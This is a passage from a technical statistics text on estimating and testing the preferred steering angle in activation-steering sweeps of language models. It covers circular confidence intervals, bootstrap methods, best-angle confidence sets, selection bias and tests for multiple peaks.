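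A repeated experiment gives a rough check on the formula. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, told a language model where other agents stood on a circle and recorded whether it moved forward, moved back or stayed. They rotated the cluster of other agents through 36 angles, in two separate batches. In one condition, Claude's response curve had a first-harmonic angle of 37.9° in one batch and 37.4° in the other. Each batch had 24 responses per angle, scored −1, 0 or 1, and the amplitude was at least 0.94. The formula therefore gives a standard error of at most about 3°, which is consistent with the half-degree difference between batches.

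### An interval that can become the whole circle

The delta method gives a finite interval even when the behaviour doesn't depend on the angle. A better interval comes from testing each candidate angle θ. If θ is the true phase, the coefficient arrow should have no sideways component relative to it, apart from noise. That component is β₂ cos θ − β₁ sin θ = A sin(θ̂ − θ), and its standard error is se. Keeping every angle that a 5% test does not reject gives

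|sin(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ 1.96 se/A

The interval around θ̂ therefore has a half-width of arcsin(1.96 se/A). If 1.96 se is larger than A, every angle passes and the interval is the whole circle. The method is a version of Fieller's, which puts confidence limits on the ratio of two means, here β₂/β₁, the tangent of the preferred angle. *Synthetic observations of internal gravity waves in the solar atmosphere* (2019) takes a phase interval with the same sine from spectral analysis.

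von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, construct Fieller's limits with a drawing. They put an error ellipse around the estimated pair of means and draw the two tangents to it from the origin. With equal, uncorrelated errors, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1.96 se at a distance A, and each tangent makes an angle of arcsin(1.96 se/A) with the line to its centre. If the origin lies inside the ellipse, there are no tangents and the data exclude nothing.

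For 36 angles, 104 prompts and a success rate near 0.5, σ is √(0.25/104) = 0.049 and se is 0.0116. With independent errors, the 95% intervals are:

| Amplitude | Delta method | Fieller-type interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | ±3.2° | ±3.2° |
| 0.1 | ±13° | ±13° |
| 0.05 | ±26° | ±27° |
| 0.03 | ±43° | ±49° |
| 0.02 | ±65° | whole circle |

At an amplitude of 0.4, the rates run from 0.1 to 0.9. Rates near these extremes vary less than a rate of 0.5, and allowing for this narrows the interval to ±3.0°.

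In the last row, the delta interval excludes almost two-thirds of the circle without justification. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that a confidence interval method for ratios can miss its stated level by an arbitrary amount if it never returns an unbounded set. A similar argument applies to angles. When the amplitude is close to zero, the data look much the same whatever the true phase is. A 95% method must then include each angle in 95% of sweeps, so its intervals must cover 95% of the circle on average.

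The test on the sideways component, which gives the Fieller-type interval, also keeps a second arc opposite θ̂, because opposite angles have the same tangent. Analysts drop this arc because it corresponds to a trough, but when the amplitude is almost zero, dropping it reduces the coverage from 95% to about 90%. When the curve is flat, 15% of sweeps still yield an arc instead of the whole circle, because the limit of 1.96 applies to one coefficient and the amplitude combines two.

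The remedy is to report an arc only if a joint test of both coefficients rejects zero amplitude. With a known se, that requires an amplitude above 2.45 se, or 0.028 in the example. Cornelissen likewise describes drawing tangents for the phase limits when the joint 95% ellipse does not cover the origin, which is also when the joint test rejects zero amplitude. An amplitude at this threshold has a phase interval of ±53°, so the best angle can be very uncertain even when the angle has a significant effect.

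### Intervals when prompts are reused

When the same prompts supply the scores at every angle, the interval can use the per-prompt coefficient vectors from the T² test, with their mean z̄ and covariance matrix S. Let n = (−sin θ, cos θ) be the sideways direction for a candidate angle θ. The interval keeps θ if

|n·z̄| ≤ t √(nᵀSn/N)

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. It drops the opposite arc as before.

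In the earlier example of 20 prompts, the mean vector was (0.12, 0.09), which has an amplitude of 0.15, and each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of each mean coordinate is 0.2/√20 = 0.045, and the critical value of t is 2.09. The preferred angle is therefore 37° ± 39°, a wide interval even though the T² test gave p = 0.015. A reader could mistake its limits, 358° and 75°, for an interval covering most of the circle. *Analyzing directional errors in spatial orientation using nonparametric circular regression* (2026) recommends plotting such bounds as lower and upper pairs or on an unwrapped scale, where this interval runs from −2° to 75°.

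Ignoring the dependence can make an interval much too narrow. Suppose each of 104 prompts succeeds on one unbroken arc of 18 angles, and the arc midpoints follow a von Mises distribution that gives the average curve an amplitude of 0.4. The correct interval is then about ±11°, but assuming independence gives ±3°.

### How many prompts a given precision needs

Solving the half-width formula for N gives a rule for planning a sweep. For yes-or-no scores near 50% with independent errors, a half-width of w requires

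N = 1.92 / (K A² sin² w)

The number of prompts needed on a 36-angle grid is then:

| Amplitude | ±20° | ±10° | ±5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 45 | 176 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 177 | 703 |
| 0.05 | 183 | 708 | 2,810 |

Halving the amplitude quadruples the number of prompts needed. If the responses are independent, only their total number, NK, matters, so using 18 angles instead of 36 would require twice as many prompts.

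Successes on neighbouring angles usually go together, which makes these numbers too low. A pilot sweep gives a better basis, because it shows how much the prompts' vectors vary. If τ is their standard deviation perpendicular to the mean vector, the rule becomes

N = (1.96 τ / (A sin w))²

With τ = 0.2 and A = 0.15 from the 20-prompt example, a half-width of 10° requires 227 prompts. However, noise makes the pilot amplitude too large on average. Subtracting 2 se² from the squared amplitude corrects for this. The corrected amplitude is 0.136, which requires 276 prompts.

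### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap replaces the formulas with simulation and works for any smooth estimator. It treats the observed prompts as if they were the whole population and repeatedly draws new samples from them. For a sweep, the steps are as follows:

1. Draw N prompts at random with replacement. Keep all the scores of each drawn prompt together, across every angle and repeat, and count a prompt twice if it comes up twice.
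2. Estimate the preferred angle from the new sample with the same definition and procedure as in the original analysis, including any automatic choice of harmonics or smoothing.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times to obtain the angles θ*₁, θ*₂ and so on.
4. Convert each one to a wrapped difference from the original estimate, d = ((θ* − θ̂ + 180°) mod 360°) − 180°, which lies between −180° and 180°.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences, add them to θ̂, and remove any full turns.

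If several prompts are rewordings of one request, step 1 should draw requests instead of prompts. These steps hold the steering plane fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the plane.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) defines the usual percentile interval by taking the percentiles of the resampled estimates directly. This gives the wrong limits for angles near 0°. If the estimate is 2° and the resampled angles run from 352° through 0° to 12°, sorting the raw numbers puts the lower percentile near 0° and the upper one near 360°. The wrapped differences from the estimate run from −10° to 10° and give the correct limits. *CircaFMM* uses the same wrapping to measure the difference between two estimates of a gene's peak time.

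A symmetric interval is also possible. *Diffusion on the circle and a stochastic correlation model* (2024) describes a method from the 1980s that ranks the resampled angles by 1 − cos(θ* − θ̂). This quantity increases with |d|, the distance from θ̂, so both give the same ranking, and the 95th percentile of |d| is the interval's half-width. In *Cartesian Statistics on Spheres*, Beran (2025) uses a multiple of the same quantity to build confidence cones for mean directions in any number of dimensions. He shows that their coverage approaches the stated level in large samples if the true mean vector is not zero.

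That condition matters in sweeps too. When the curve is nearly flat, the resampled coefficient vectors still scatter around the observed vector instead of around zero, so their angles tend to fall near θ̂. A symmetric bootstrap interval for the first-harmonic phase then contains the true phase in only about two-thirds of sweeps. The joint test of the two coefficients should therefore come before the bootstrap too.

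### Why the bootstrap fails for the highest grid angle

The bootstrap relies on small changes in the data producing small changes in the estimate. But the highest-scoring grid angle stays the same until another angle scores higher, then jumps to that angle.

Suppose two angles have exactly the same true success rate and all the others are clearly worse. Over many repeated sweeps, each of the two would score highest half the time. But in any one sweep, chance puts one of them ahead, and the bootstrap resamples as if that lead were real. If Z is the observed difference between the two success rates divided by its standard error, the leading angle scores highest in a share Φ(|Z|) of the resamples, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For either angle, chosen before the sweep, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. So in one sweep in ten, one of the two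 angles scores highest in more than 95% of resamples. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the lead and its standard error shrink together.

A flat top has many such ties, and even a smooth fit works poorly there because the curvature in the delta formula is close to zero. *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* (2011) studies a related problem, a curve with a sudden jump, and argues that the ordinary bootstrap fails for the location of the jump, although it works for the model's other parameters. Steering would raise the same problem if a behaviour switched on abruptly at some angle. *Inconsistency of bootstrap* (2010) proves that the bootstrap also fails for an estimator whose error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. Drawing from a smoothed distribution or drawing fewer observations than the original sample restores validity in that case.

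For a single rounded peak, the simplest solution is to fit a curve with two or three harmonics and bootstrap its highest point. If the top is flat, a single best angle may not exist, and reporting a set of angles makes more sense.

### Sets of angles that could be the best

A confidence set for the best angle contains every tested angle that the data cannot rule out as the best. Constructing it requires no assumptions about the shape of the curve relating score to angle. The idea comes from comparisons of medical treatments and similar alternatives. Hsu (1981), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"*, derived upper limits on how far each alternative is from the best one. Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, gave two-sided intervals for the difference between each alternative and the best of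 the others. An angle is excluded from the set if the upper limit of this difference is zero, because some other angle is then at least as good.

Nakayama (2008), in *Asymptotically Valid Single-Stage Multiple-Comparison Procedures*, gives a large-sample formula. Let Yᵢ be the average score at angle i, and Wᵢⱼ the standard error of Yᵢ − Yⱼ. Angle i stays in the set if

Yᵢ − Yⱼ + γWᵢⱼ > 0 for every other angle j

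where γ satisfies Φ(γ) = 0.95^(1/(K − 1)). For 36 angles, γ is just under 3.

These sets are often wide because a curve changes slowly near its peak. With an amplitude of 0.4, the success rate falls by 0.4(1 − cos 10°) = 0.006 in the first 10°. If the peak rate is 0.9, we would need about 19,000 independent responses at each of the two angles for this difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. With 104 responses per angle and averages that happen to lie exactly on the curve, the set given by Nakayama's formula includes all 11 angles that are within 50° of the peak.

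The cosine fit gave ±3° for the same data because it uses all 36 averages and assumes the curve's shape. This is compatible with the finding that comparing pairs of averages cannot separate angles 50° apart. The fit is more than precise enough for choosing an operating angle, since an error of 3° lowers the success rate by less than 0.001. An experimenter willing to accept a success rate 0.02 below the maximum could use any angle within 18° of the peak.

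Nakayama's formula assumes that the estimates for the alternatives are independent, which is false when the alternatives share prompts. Two other methods allow for shared prompts. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) introduced the first, for comparing economic forecasts. In a sweep, the analyst starts with all the angles and tests whether their true scores are equal. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the angle with the weakest performance and tests the rest again. The set consists of the angles that remain when a test first fails to reject. Every test uses the 5% level, and in large samples the set contains all of the best angles with at least 95% probability.

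The analyst can obtain the critical values by resampling whole prompts, which preserves the dependence between angles. The test and the removal rule have to match. In a later correction, Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) report that a programming error in the original simulations paired the removal rule for the maximum t-statistic with a test based on the minimum. To match them when higher scores are better, the analyst computes how many standard errors each angle is below the set's average, then tests the largest shortfall and removes that angle.

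Noisy data leave many angles in the set, which Hansen and colleagues consider a strength. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, object that the sets tend to be very wide in practice and slow to compute. Their alternative splits the prompts in half. For each angle r, the first half is used to choose the strongest competitor, either the angle with the highest average or the one with the largest lead over r in standard errors. A one-sided paired t-test on the second half then checks whether this competitor beats r. The set contains every angle for which the test does not reject.

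The split is needed because choosing and testing the competitor on the same prompts would make its lead look more reliable than it is. The method remains valid under strong dependence between angles and needs no correction for running 36 tests. Its guarantee is weaker when several angles tie for best: each has a 95% chance of being in the set, whereas the method of Hansen and colleagues is designed to include them all at once. In the example with amplitude 0.4, independent errors and averages exactly on the curve, the split-sample set has nine angles, from 40° below the peak to 40° above it.

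### The score at the best angle is too high

Suppose the true success rate is 50% at every angle. With 104 independent responses at each of 36 angles, each average has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The largest of 36 independent normal values lies on average 2.12 standard deviations above their mean, so the best angle will show a success rate of about

50% + 2.12 × 4.9% = 60%

An ordinary 95% interval around 60% runs from 51% to 70% and excludes the true rate. In more than half of such sweeps, the interval at the best angle lies entirely above 50%. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (Benjamini, Hechtlinger and Stark, 2019) describes the general problem that intervals for parameters chosen using the same data usually cover the true values less often than their stated rate.

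Using the same prompts at every angle reduces this bias, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores equally and doesn't affect which angle scores highest. If half the prompts succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%, regardless of angle, sharing prompts lowers the expected maximum from 60% to 56%. Prompts whose success rates vary with the angle still contribute to the bias.

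Selection biases the peak of a fitted cosine much less than it biases the highest raw average. On the flat curve with independent errors, the fitted peak averages 51.4%, because the fit has only two coefficients that can follow the noise. But the estimate depends on the assumed shape, and a cosine would underestimate a sharp peak. More flexible curves bring back some of the selection bias. Bootstrapping the height doesn't reliably solve this either. *Local optimization-based statistical inference* (2015) simulated intervals for the minimum of an unknown curve, which is the same problem with the sign reversed, and the bootstrap had poor coverage for all four curves tested.

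One way to get an interval that is valid for whichever angle the experimenter picks is to make all 36 intervals valid at once. Bonferroni's method does this by replacing 1.96 with 3.20, which widens the interval around 60% to between 45% and 76%. The 60% in the middle is still biased.

### Choosing and reporting on different prompts

The cleanest solution is to choose the angle on one set of prompts and report its score on another. On the flat curve, the new score will average 50%, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Testing 104 new prompts at the chosen angle and again without steering adds only 208 responses, about 6% of the 3,744 in a sweep the size of Vu and Nguyen's. The new responses also allow a paired comparison with the unsteered model.

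New generations for the old prompts are not enough, because greedy decoding would repeat the old scores and sampling would still favour an angle that happened to suit those prompts. If no new prompts are available, the experimenter can choose the angle on 52 of the original 104 and report the score on the other 52. The interval is then wide, about ±14 percentage points for a rate near 50%.

Nested resampling uses the data more fully. For example, an experimenter could divide the 104 prompts into eight groups of 13. For each group in turn, the experimenter chooses the best angle using the other 91 prompts, then measures the score at that angle on the 13 held-out prompts. The reported score is the average over the eight groups, so every prompt counts once, and no prompt is scored at an angle it was used to choose.

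The result estimates how well the selection procedure performs with 91 prompts, not the score at one particular angle, because different groups may lead to different angles. If the chosen angles span a wide arc, the curve probably has a broad peak or varies little with the angle. Dividing the standard deviation of the eight averages by √8 gives only a rough standard error, because the averages are not independent. Any two of the angles were chosen using mostly the same prompts.

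A bootstrap version draws prompts with replacement, chooses the angle on the drawn prompts, and scores it on those left out, which are about 38 of the 104 each time. Dividing a bootstrap sample into a group for choosing the angle and a group for scoring it doesn't keep the two steps separate, because copies of one prompt could end up in both groups. Every other choice that depended on the scores also has to be made without the held-out prompts. If the experimenter compared several layers or planes and kept the one with the highest peak score, each round of resampling has to repeat that comparison using only the drawn prompts.

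## Testing whether a behaviour has more than one peak

The plot of a sweep may show a smaller bump away from the main peak. Deciding whether the bump is real requires a test for the number of peaks in the response curve, but most published tests count the modes of a sample of directions instead.

The average response curve can have a different number of peaks than the distribution of preferred angles has modes. Suppose every prompt's response curve has a large peak near 40° and a smaller one near 220°. The average curve then has two peaks, but every preferred angle is close to 40°, so the preferred angles have one mode. Now suppose half the prompts follow 0.5 + 0.3 cos(θ − 20°) and the other half follow 0.5 + 0.3 cos(θ − 200°). The preferred angles have two modes, but the average response is 50% at every angle, so the average curve has no peak.

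Like tests of uniformity, tests for modes suit a sample with one preferred angle per prompt, but not a pooled list of successful angles.

### Smoothing a sample until one mode remains

Most tests for modes start from a kernel density estimate, which replaces each observed angle Θᵢ with a small hump and averages the humps. With von Mises humps, the estimate is

f̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ exp(κ cos(θ − Θᵢ)) / (2π I₀(κ))

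A small κ gives wide humps that merge into one, while a very large κ gives almost every observation its own mode. In 1981 Silverman proposed using the amount of smoothing as evidence of the number of modes in data on a line. The critical bandwidth for k modes is the least smoothing that leaves at most k of them. A little smoothing is enough to merge the accidental bumps in a sample from a single cluster, but merging two real clusters takes a lot.

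The von Mises kernel is a poor choice for this purpose. Huckemann, Kim and colleagues show in *The circular SiZer, inferred persistence of shape parameters* (2014) that smoothing with κ above ½ can create modes. In their example, a distribution with two modes has three after smoothing with κ = 6. More smoothing can therefore add modes, which makes the critical bandwidth ambiguous. Under mild conditions, only the wrapped normal kernel avoids this. It is a normal curve wrapped around the circle. With a standard deviation of h radians, it multiplies the p-th harmonic of the sample by exp(−p²h²/2). For the 13 pigeon bearings discussed earlier, the estimate keeps two modes until h reaches about 1.3 radians (74°).

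Judging whether a critical bandwidth of 74° is unusually large is harder on a circle than on a line. Bolón, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2024) explain in *A likelihood ratio test for circular multimodality* that the critical bandwidth's distribution depends on the curvature of the true density at each of its modes and troughs. A single-mode density on a line can have just one such point, but a circular density always has at least two. Circular tests therefore use the critical bandwidth only as one part of the procedure.

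Software for data on a line is easier to find. The Python package *critband* (2026) and the R package *Multimode* (2018) both compute critical bandwidths and excess mass, a statistic explained below. *critband* also offers the dip test, which measures the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and the closest single-mode one. According to *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (2016), the dip and the excess mass are the same statistic up to a constant factor when the null hypothesis is a single mode. An analyst can use these packages on angles if a wide arc contains no observations, because cutting the circle there avoids splitting a cluster and turning one mode into two.

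### Tests for the number of modes on a circle

Fisher and Marron published a test for the number of modes in circular data in 2001. To test for a single mode, it smooths the sample just enough to leave one, then uses Watson's U² to measure how far the sample lies from the smoothed density. It gets the p-value by drawing new samples from the smoothed density and repeating both steps.

The test's false-positive rate can be far from the nominal level. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Benali and colleagues (*Fire seasonality identification with multimodality tests*, 2018) ran it at the 5% level on samples from ten single-mode distributions. With 1,000 angles per sample, it falsely found extra modes in 72% of samples from one sharply peaked distribution and in under 1% from another. Bolón and colleagues suggest that the critical bandwidth smooths too much to fit the cumulative distribution well, so U² can be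 large even when the null hypothesis is true.

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues replaced U² with the excess mass. Pick a density level λ and choose k separate arcs to maximise

(share of the sample in the arcs) − λ × (total length of the arcs)

The statistic is the largest gain, over all λ, from allowing k + 1 arcs instead of k. For example, suppose half the angles lie on one 40° arc, 30% lie on the opposite 40° arc, and the rest are spread evenly between them. At λ = 0.22% per degree, two arcs score 0.5 + 0.3 − 80λ = 0.62. The best single arc scores 0.41, whether it covers only the larger cluster or stretches across both. The gain is 0.21, the largest for any λ.

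The test is calibrated by simulating from the kernel estimate at the critical bandwidth, after reshaping it slightly at each mode and trough. This makes the ratio |f″|/f³ at those points match a separate estimate from the data, because in large samples the statistic's distribution depends on the density only through these ratios. The proof of this is for data on a line. Across the ten single-mode distributions and three sample sizes, the false-positive rate of the 5% test ranged from 1% to 6%. With 100 angles, the test detected two clear clusters in 97% of samples, but two nearly overlapping ones in only 8%.

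Bolón and colleagues' own test compares likelihoods. It scores each bandwidth by how well the density estimated from all the other angles predicts each observed angle. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the best bandwidth overall and the best one that leaves at most k modes. The p-value comes from samples drawn from the estimate at the critical bandwidth. They compared the tests for a single mode at the 5% level:

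| True distribution | Excess mass, 100 angles | Likelihood ratio, 100 angles | Excess mass, 500 angles | Likelihood ratio, 500 angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, confined to half the circle | 4% | 6% | 3% | 14% |
| Two equal clusters, 143° apart | 24% | 29% | 71% | 72% |
| Two equal clusters, 115° apart | 9% | 8% | 22% | 29% |
| Opposite clusters with 90% and 10% of the angles | 3% | 38% | 10% | 90% |
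| Opposite clusters with 95% and 5% of the angles | 4% | 21% | 4% | 51% |

The likelihood-ratio test is much better at finding a small second group, such as one prompt in ten that responds on the far side of the circle. However, its false-positive rate in the first row grows with the sample size, reaching 16% with 1,000 angles. The test assumes that the density is above zero everywhere. Preferred angles could easily leave part of the circle empty, and the excess-mass test is safer in that case. With about 100 prompts, neither test reliably detects clusters unless they are well separated. Bolón and colleagues have published their code and plan to add the test to the R package *NPCirc*.

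They also applied both tests to 1,988 flight directions of migrating raptors, recorded in Mexico after two wind farms were built. Both gave p-values below 0.001. This is surprising because they designed one of their simulated distributions to resemble these data, and on samples of 1,000 angles from it, the likelihood-ratio test rejected only 18% of the time and the excess-mass test 8%. The real bearings must differ from that distribution in some way. The second group may be more distinct, but rounded bearings or birds flying together could also produce small p-values.

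Preferred angles from a 10° grid need random shifts here too, because ties can considerably change the excess-mass statistic. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues gave each wildfire in their data a random time within its recorded day. The equivalent for a 10° grid is a random shift of up to 5° either way.

### Mixtures of von Mises distributions

A mixture model describes the sample as several von Mises clusters, each with its own share, centre and concentration. One advantage is that it estimates each cluster's size and location. The R package *BAMBI* (2017) fits such models to single angles and pairs of angles.

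However, the number of components in a mixture can exceed the number of modes. Two equal components with concentration κ and centres 2d apart produce two modes only if

κ sin² d > cos d

An equal mixture of two von Mises distributions, both with κ = 2, has two peaks only if their centres are more than 77° apart. A single lopsided or flat-topped cluster can also need two components for a good fit. If two components fit better than one, an analyst should therefore count the peaks of the fitted density before claiming two preferred angles.

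Maximum likelihood can also fail because the likelihood of a von Mises mixture has no upper limit, as Salvador and Gatto (2021) point out in *Bayesian tests of symmetry for the generalized von Mises distribution*. If one component is centred exactly on an observed angle, the likelihood tends to infinity as that component's κ grows. Repeated grid angles make the fitting software more likely to converge on such a spike. Setting an upper limit on κ, or using a prior that puts little weight on large values, avoids this.

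### Slope maps

Oliveira, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2012), in *CircSiZer*, offer a visual alternative that doesn't require choosing one level of smoothing. Their map has concentric rings, one for each value of the smoothing parameter κ. Colours on each ring show whether a bootstrap interval indicates that the smoothed density is rising (blue), falling (red) or neither (purple) at that angle. Grey marks angles with too few data. A peak appears as blue followed by red, reading clockwise. For one simulated distribution with three modes, the map showed two of them with a sample of 200 angles and all three with 500.

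The method also works for regression, so analysts can apply it to a sweep. It uses the same kind of local fit as the periodic smoothers described earlier and colours the map by the sign of the slope. (The published formula has sin(θ − θₖ) instead of sin(θₖ − θ), which would swap blue and red.) A believable second peak should appear as a second blue–red pair on many neighbouring rings.

The published version needs three changes for steering data. Its bootstrap resamples individual responses, but a sweep requires resampling whole prompts. Its intervals apply to one angle at a time, so a map with hundreds of angles will have some coloured patches by chance. Taking the critical value from the largest standardised error around the ring corrects for this. It also uses the von Mises kernel, which can add peaks. *WiZer*, a version for samples by Huckemann and colleagues, uses the wrapped normal kernel.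 If the analyst fixes a minimum amount of smoothing in advance, then in large samples *WiZer* has at most a 5% chance of showing more peaks than the true density has. Huckemann and colleagues supply an R package.

### A significant second harmonic is not a second peak

It is tempting to fit two harmonics to a sweep and treat a significant second harmonic as evidence of a second peak. But a small second harmonic only makes a single peak lopsided, sharper or flatter. To see when it creates a peak, measure angles from a peak of the second harmonic and write the curve as

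m(θ) = β₀ + A cos(θ − Δ) + B cos 2θ

where Δ is the distance from that peak to the peak of the first harmonic. Let a = A cos Δ and b = A sin Δ, so that the first harmonic is a cos θ + b sin θ. As B grows from zero, a new peak and a new trough appear together at one point. At that point, the slope and the second derivative are both zero:

−a sin θ + b cos θ − 2B sin 2θ = 0

−a cos θ − b sin θ − 4B cos 2θ = 0

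Solving these equations for a and b gives

a = −4B cos³ θ,  b = 4B sin³ θ

Since cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, it follows that |a|^(2/3) + |b|^(2/3) = (4B)^(2/3). The curve therefore has a second peak when

B/A > ¼ (|cos Δ|^(2/3) + |sin Δ|^(2/3))^(3/2)

| Δ | Ratio B/A needed for a second peak |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.25 |
| 5° | 0.33 |
| 10° | 0.37 |
| 20° | 0.44 |
| 30° | 0.48 |
| 45° | 0.50 |

From 45° to 90° the thresholds fall back to 0.25 in the same way. At Δ = 0° the second peak appears opposite the main one, and at 90° the main peak splits in two. A second peak never appears when the ratio is below 0.25 and always appears when it is above 0.5. The lopsided curve used in earlier sections, 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ + 0.15 sin 2θ, has Δ = 45° and a ratio of exactly 0.5, so it flattens out at 270° without forming a peak there.

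The rule also applies to the log-odds coefficients of a logistic regression, because the log-odds and the success rate peak at the same angles. It applies to the generalised von Mises distribution too, because its log-density has two harmonics and peaks at the same angles as the density. Salvador and Gatto give the condition for a second peak when the harmonics are aligned as κ₁ < 4κ₂. This is the same as κ₂/κ₁ > 0.25, the threshold in the first row.

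The evidence for a second peak depends on how far the fitted curve is from the closest curve without one, which can be much less than the second harmonic's distance from zero. Suppose a sweep gives the fitted curve 0.5 + 0.3 cos θ + 0.18 sin 2θ, with 104 independent responses at each of 36 angles. Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.0116, so the second harmonic is more than 15 standard errors from zero. The fitted curve has a second peak at 251°, but it is only 2.6 percentage points higher than the dip at 289°. If A and B are the coefficients of cos θ and sin 2θ, the closest curve without a second peak has B = A/2. The fit is (0.18 − 0.15)/√1.25 = 0.027 away from that curve, which is 2.3 standard errors and gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01.

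With three or more harmonics, this threshold no longer applies. Take a behaviour that always occurs on one half of the circle and never on the other. Its response curve is a single plateau, but the best fit with three harmonics is about

0.5 + 0.64 cos θ − 0.21 cos 3θ

This curve has peaks at 45°, 180° and 315°, although its second harmonic is zero. The extra peaks are ripples, which appear because a few smooth waves cannot reproduce a steep edge. More prompts would make the ripples more statistically significant, so a test that relies on harmonics can find strong evidence of several peaks when the behaviour has a single plateau.

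### A test for extra peaks in a sweep

This test assumes no formula for the curve. A set of average scores is single-peaked if it rises or stays level along one arc of the circle and falls or stays level along the rest. For any choice of the two arcs, monotone regression finds the closest such set by replacing neighbouring averages that break the order with their mean. The best single-peaked fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors over all choices of arcs. A fit that allows a second peak divides the circle into four arcs that alternately rise and fall. On a 36-angle grid there are 1,260 ways to choose two arcs and 117,810 ways to choose four. A computer can check them all quickly because it fits each possible arc only once and then adds up the errors.

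The test then has five steps:

1. Average the scores at each angle to get Yₖ. Fit the best curve with at most one peak, m̂ₖ, and the best with at most two. T is the reduction in the sum of squared errors.
2. Draw N prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's scores at all angles together, and compute new averages Y*ₖ.
3. Form the simulated averages m̂ₖ + Y*ₖ − Yₖ. Their underlying curve has one peak, and their noise has the same dependence between angles as the real data.
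4. Fit both curves to the simulated averages and compute the reduction T*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 M times. The p-value is (1 + number of T* at least as large as T)/(1 + M).

If the test rejects a single peak, the analyst can compare two peaks with three in the same way.

Suppose a sweep at 45° steps gives success rates of 50%, 80%, 60%, 30%, 20%, 40%, 30% and 40%, starting from 0°. The rates have a main peak at 45° and a small one at 225°. The best single-peaked fit falls from 45° to 180° and rises from 180° through 0° to 45°, replacing the 40% and 30% at 225° and 270° with 35%. Its squared error is 5² + 5² = 50, and the two-peaked fit has no error, so T is 50. With 104 independent responses per angle, the 10-point drop between 225° and 270° is only about 1.5 standard errors, and noise could easily produce a dip of that size somewhere on the circle.

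Simulation is necessary because T has no standard reference distribution. Noise creates extra bumps more easily on a flat curve than on a steep one, so the typical size of T depends on the true curve. Bolón and colleagues found the same with their likelihood statistic. It was exactly zero in 4% to 38% of samples of 1,000 angles, depending on which of five single-mode distributions the angles came from.

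Tests on curves that only rise or only fall have been calibrated in a similar way. *Central limit theorems for the L_p-error of smooth isotonic estimators* (2018) measures the distance between a monotone fit and an unrestricted one, and takes the critical value from a bootstrap. *Testing equality of functions under monotonicity constraints* (2012) proves that simulating from a suitable monotone fit gives the correct error rate in large samples when the test compares several curves. Neither paper covers single-peaked curves on a circle or prompts shared between angles, so analysts should check the error rate on simulated sweeps that resemble their own. The test will probably be conservative, because the single-peaked fit replaces each reversal with a flat stretch, where noise produces extra bumps most easily, which tends to make T* large.

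A second set of prompts can confirm the result with far fewer angles. The experimenter picks the two apparent peaks (45° and 225° in the example) and the lowest point in each of the two arcs between them (180° and 270°). If the true rate at each peak is higher than at both low points, the curve must have at least two peaks. The experimenter checks this with four one-sided paired t-tests on the new prompts. No correction for multiple testing is needed because all four tests must be significant at the 5% level. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability takes about 310 new prompts if the rates are near 50% and the responses are independent. Detecting the 2.6-point rise in the earlier example would take more than 4,500, and a peak that small would rarely matter in practice.

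### What a second peak could mean

A real second peak in the scores can still have several causes. Two of them are easy to check and are unrelated to how the model represents the behaviour.

The second peak may come from grading errors. The error rates would have to vary with the angle, because constant rates cannot create a peak. To check this, people who don't know the angles can label responses from both peaks and both low points. If the second peak is missing from their labels, it came from the grader.

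Incoherent text may also produce a peak, particularly when the score depends on the absence of certain words. Plotting the share of all responses that are both coherent and cheerful avoids this problem. Discarding the incoherent responses and computing the rate among the rest would compare different sets of prompts at different angles. If a peak at 0° in a rotate-by sweep comes only from the damage that rotation does at other angles, a sweep in a random plane will also peak at 0°.

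If the second peak remains after these checks, the prompts may fall into two groups with different preferred angles. Two groups can produce two peaks only if the individual curves have narrower peaks than a cosine with one cycle per turn, because averaging such cosines gives another cosine with a single peak. To test for two groups, the experimenter generates several responses per prompt and angle, sorts the prompts by preferred angle using half of the responses, and plots each group's curve using the other half. Using the same responses for both steps would create two groups out of noise. Greedy decoding gives the same response every time, so the experimenter can use rewordings of each prompt instead of repeats. If both groups still show both peaks, the grouping doesn't explain them. In a rotate-by sweep, the groups may differ only in their starting angles. Plotting the curves against the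 final angle would reveal this.

The remaining explanation is a second feature in the plane. A plane built for happiness may also contain part of the direction for, say, excitement, and a grader that rates positive emotion would reward both. The experimenter can estimate a steering direction v for excitement from its own pairs of texts. Its angle in the plane is

ψ = atan2(v·b2, v·b1)

If excitement causes the second peak, the peak should be near ψ, and the responses there should sound more excited than content. A stronger test replaces b2 with an axis perpendicular to both b1 and v. In the new plane, v can point only towards 0° or 180°, so a peak caused by v should move. If the peak stays at the same angle, it needs another explanation. This test is informative only if ψ is well away from 0° and 180°.

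### Outputs with several categories

Many behaviours have more than two outcomes, each with its own arc of steering angles. Vu and Nguyen, for instance, show one prompt producing four kinds of response at four angles. A yes-or-no score merges these categories. If two merged categories occupy separate arcs, the score has a second peak, so the number of peaks depends on how the experimenter defined success.

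Categories also compete, because their rates must add up to 100% at every angle. Suppose a grader labels each response neutral, warm or playful. Relative to neutral, let the log-odds of warm be 2 cos θ and those of playful 5 cos θ − 3. Both are highest at 0°, and neither has a second harmonic. The rate of warm responses is

exp(2 cos θ) / (1 + exp(2 cos θ) + exp(5 cos θ − 3))

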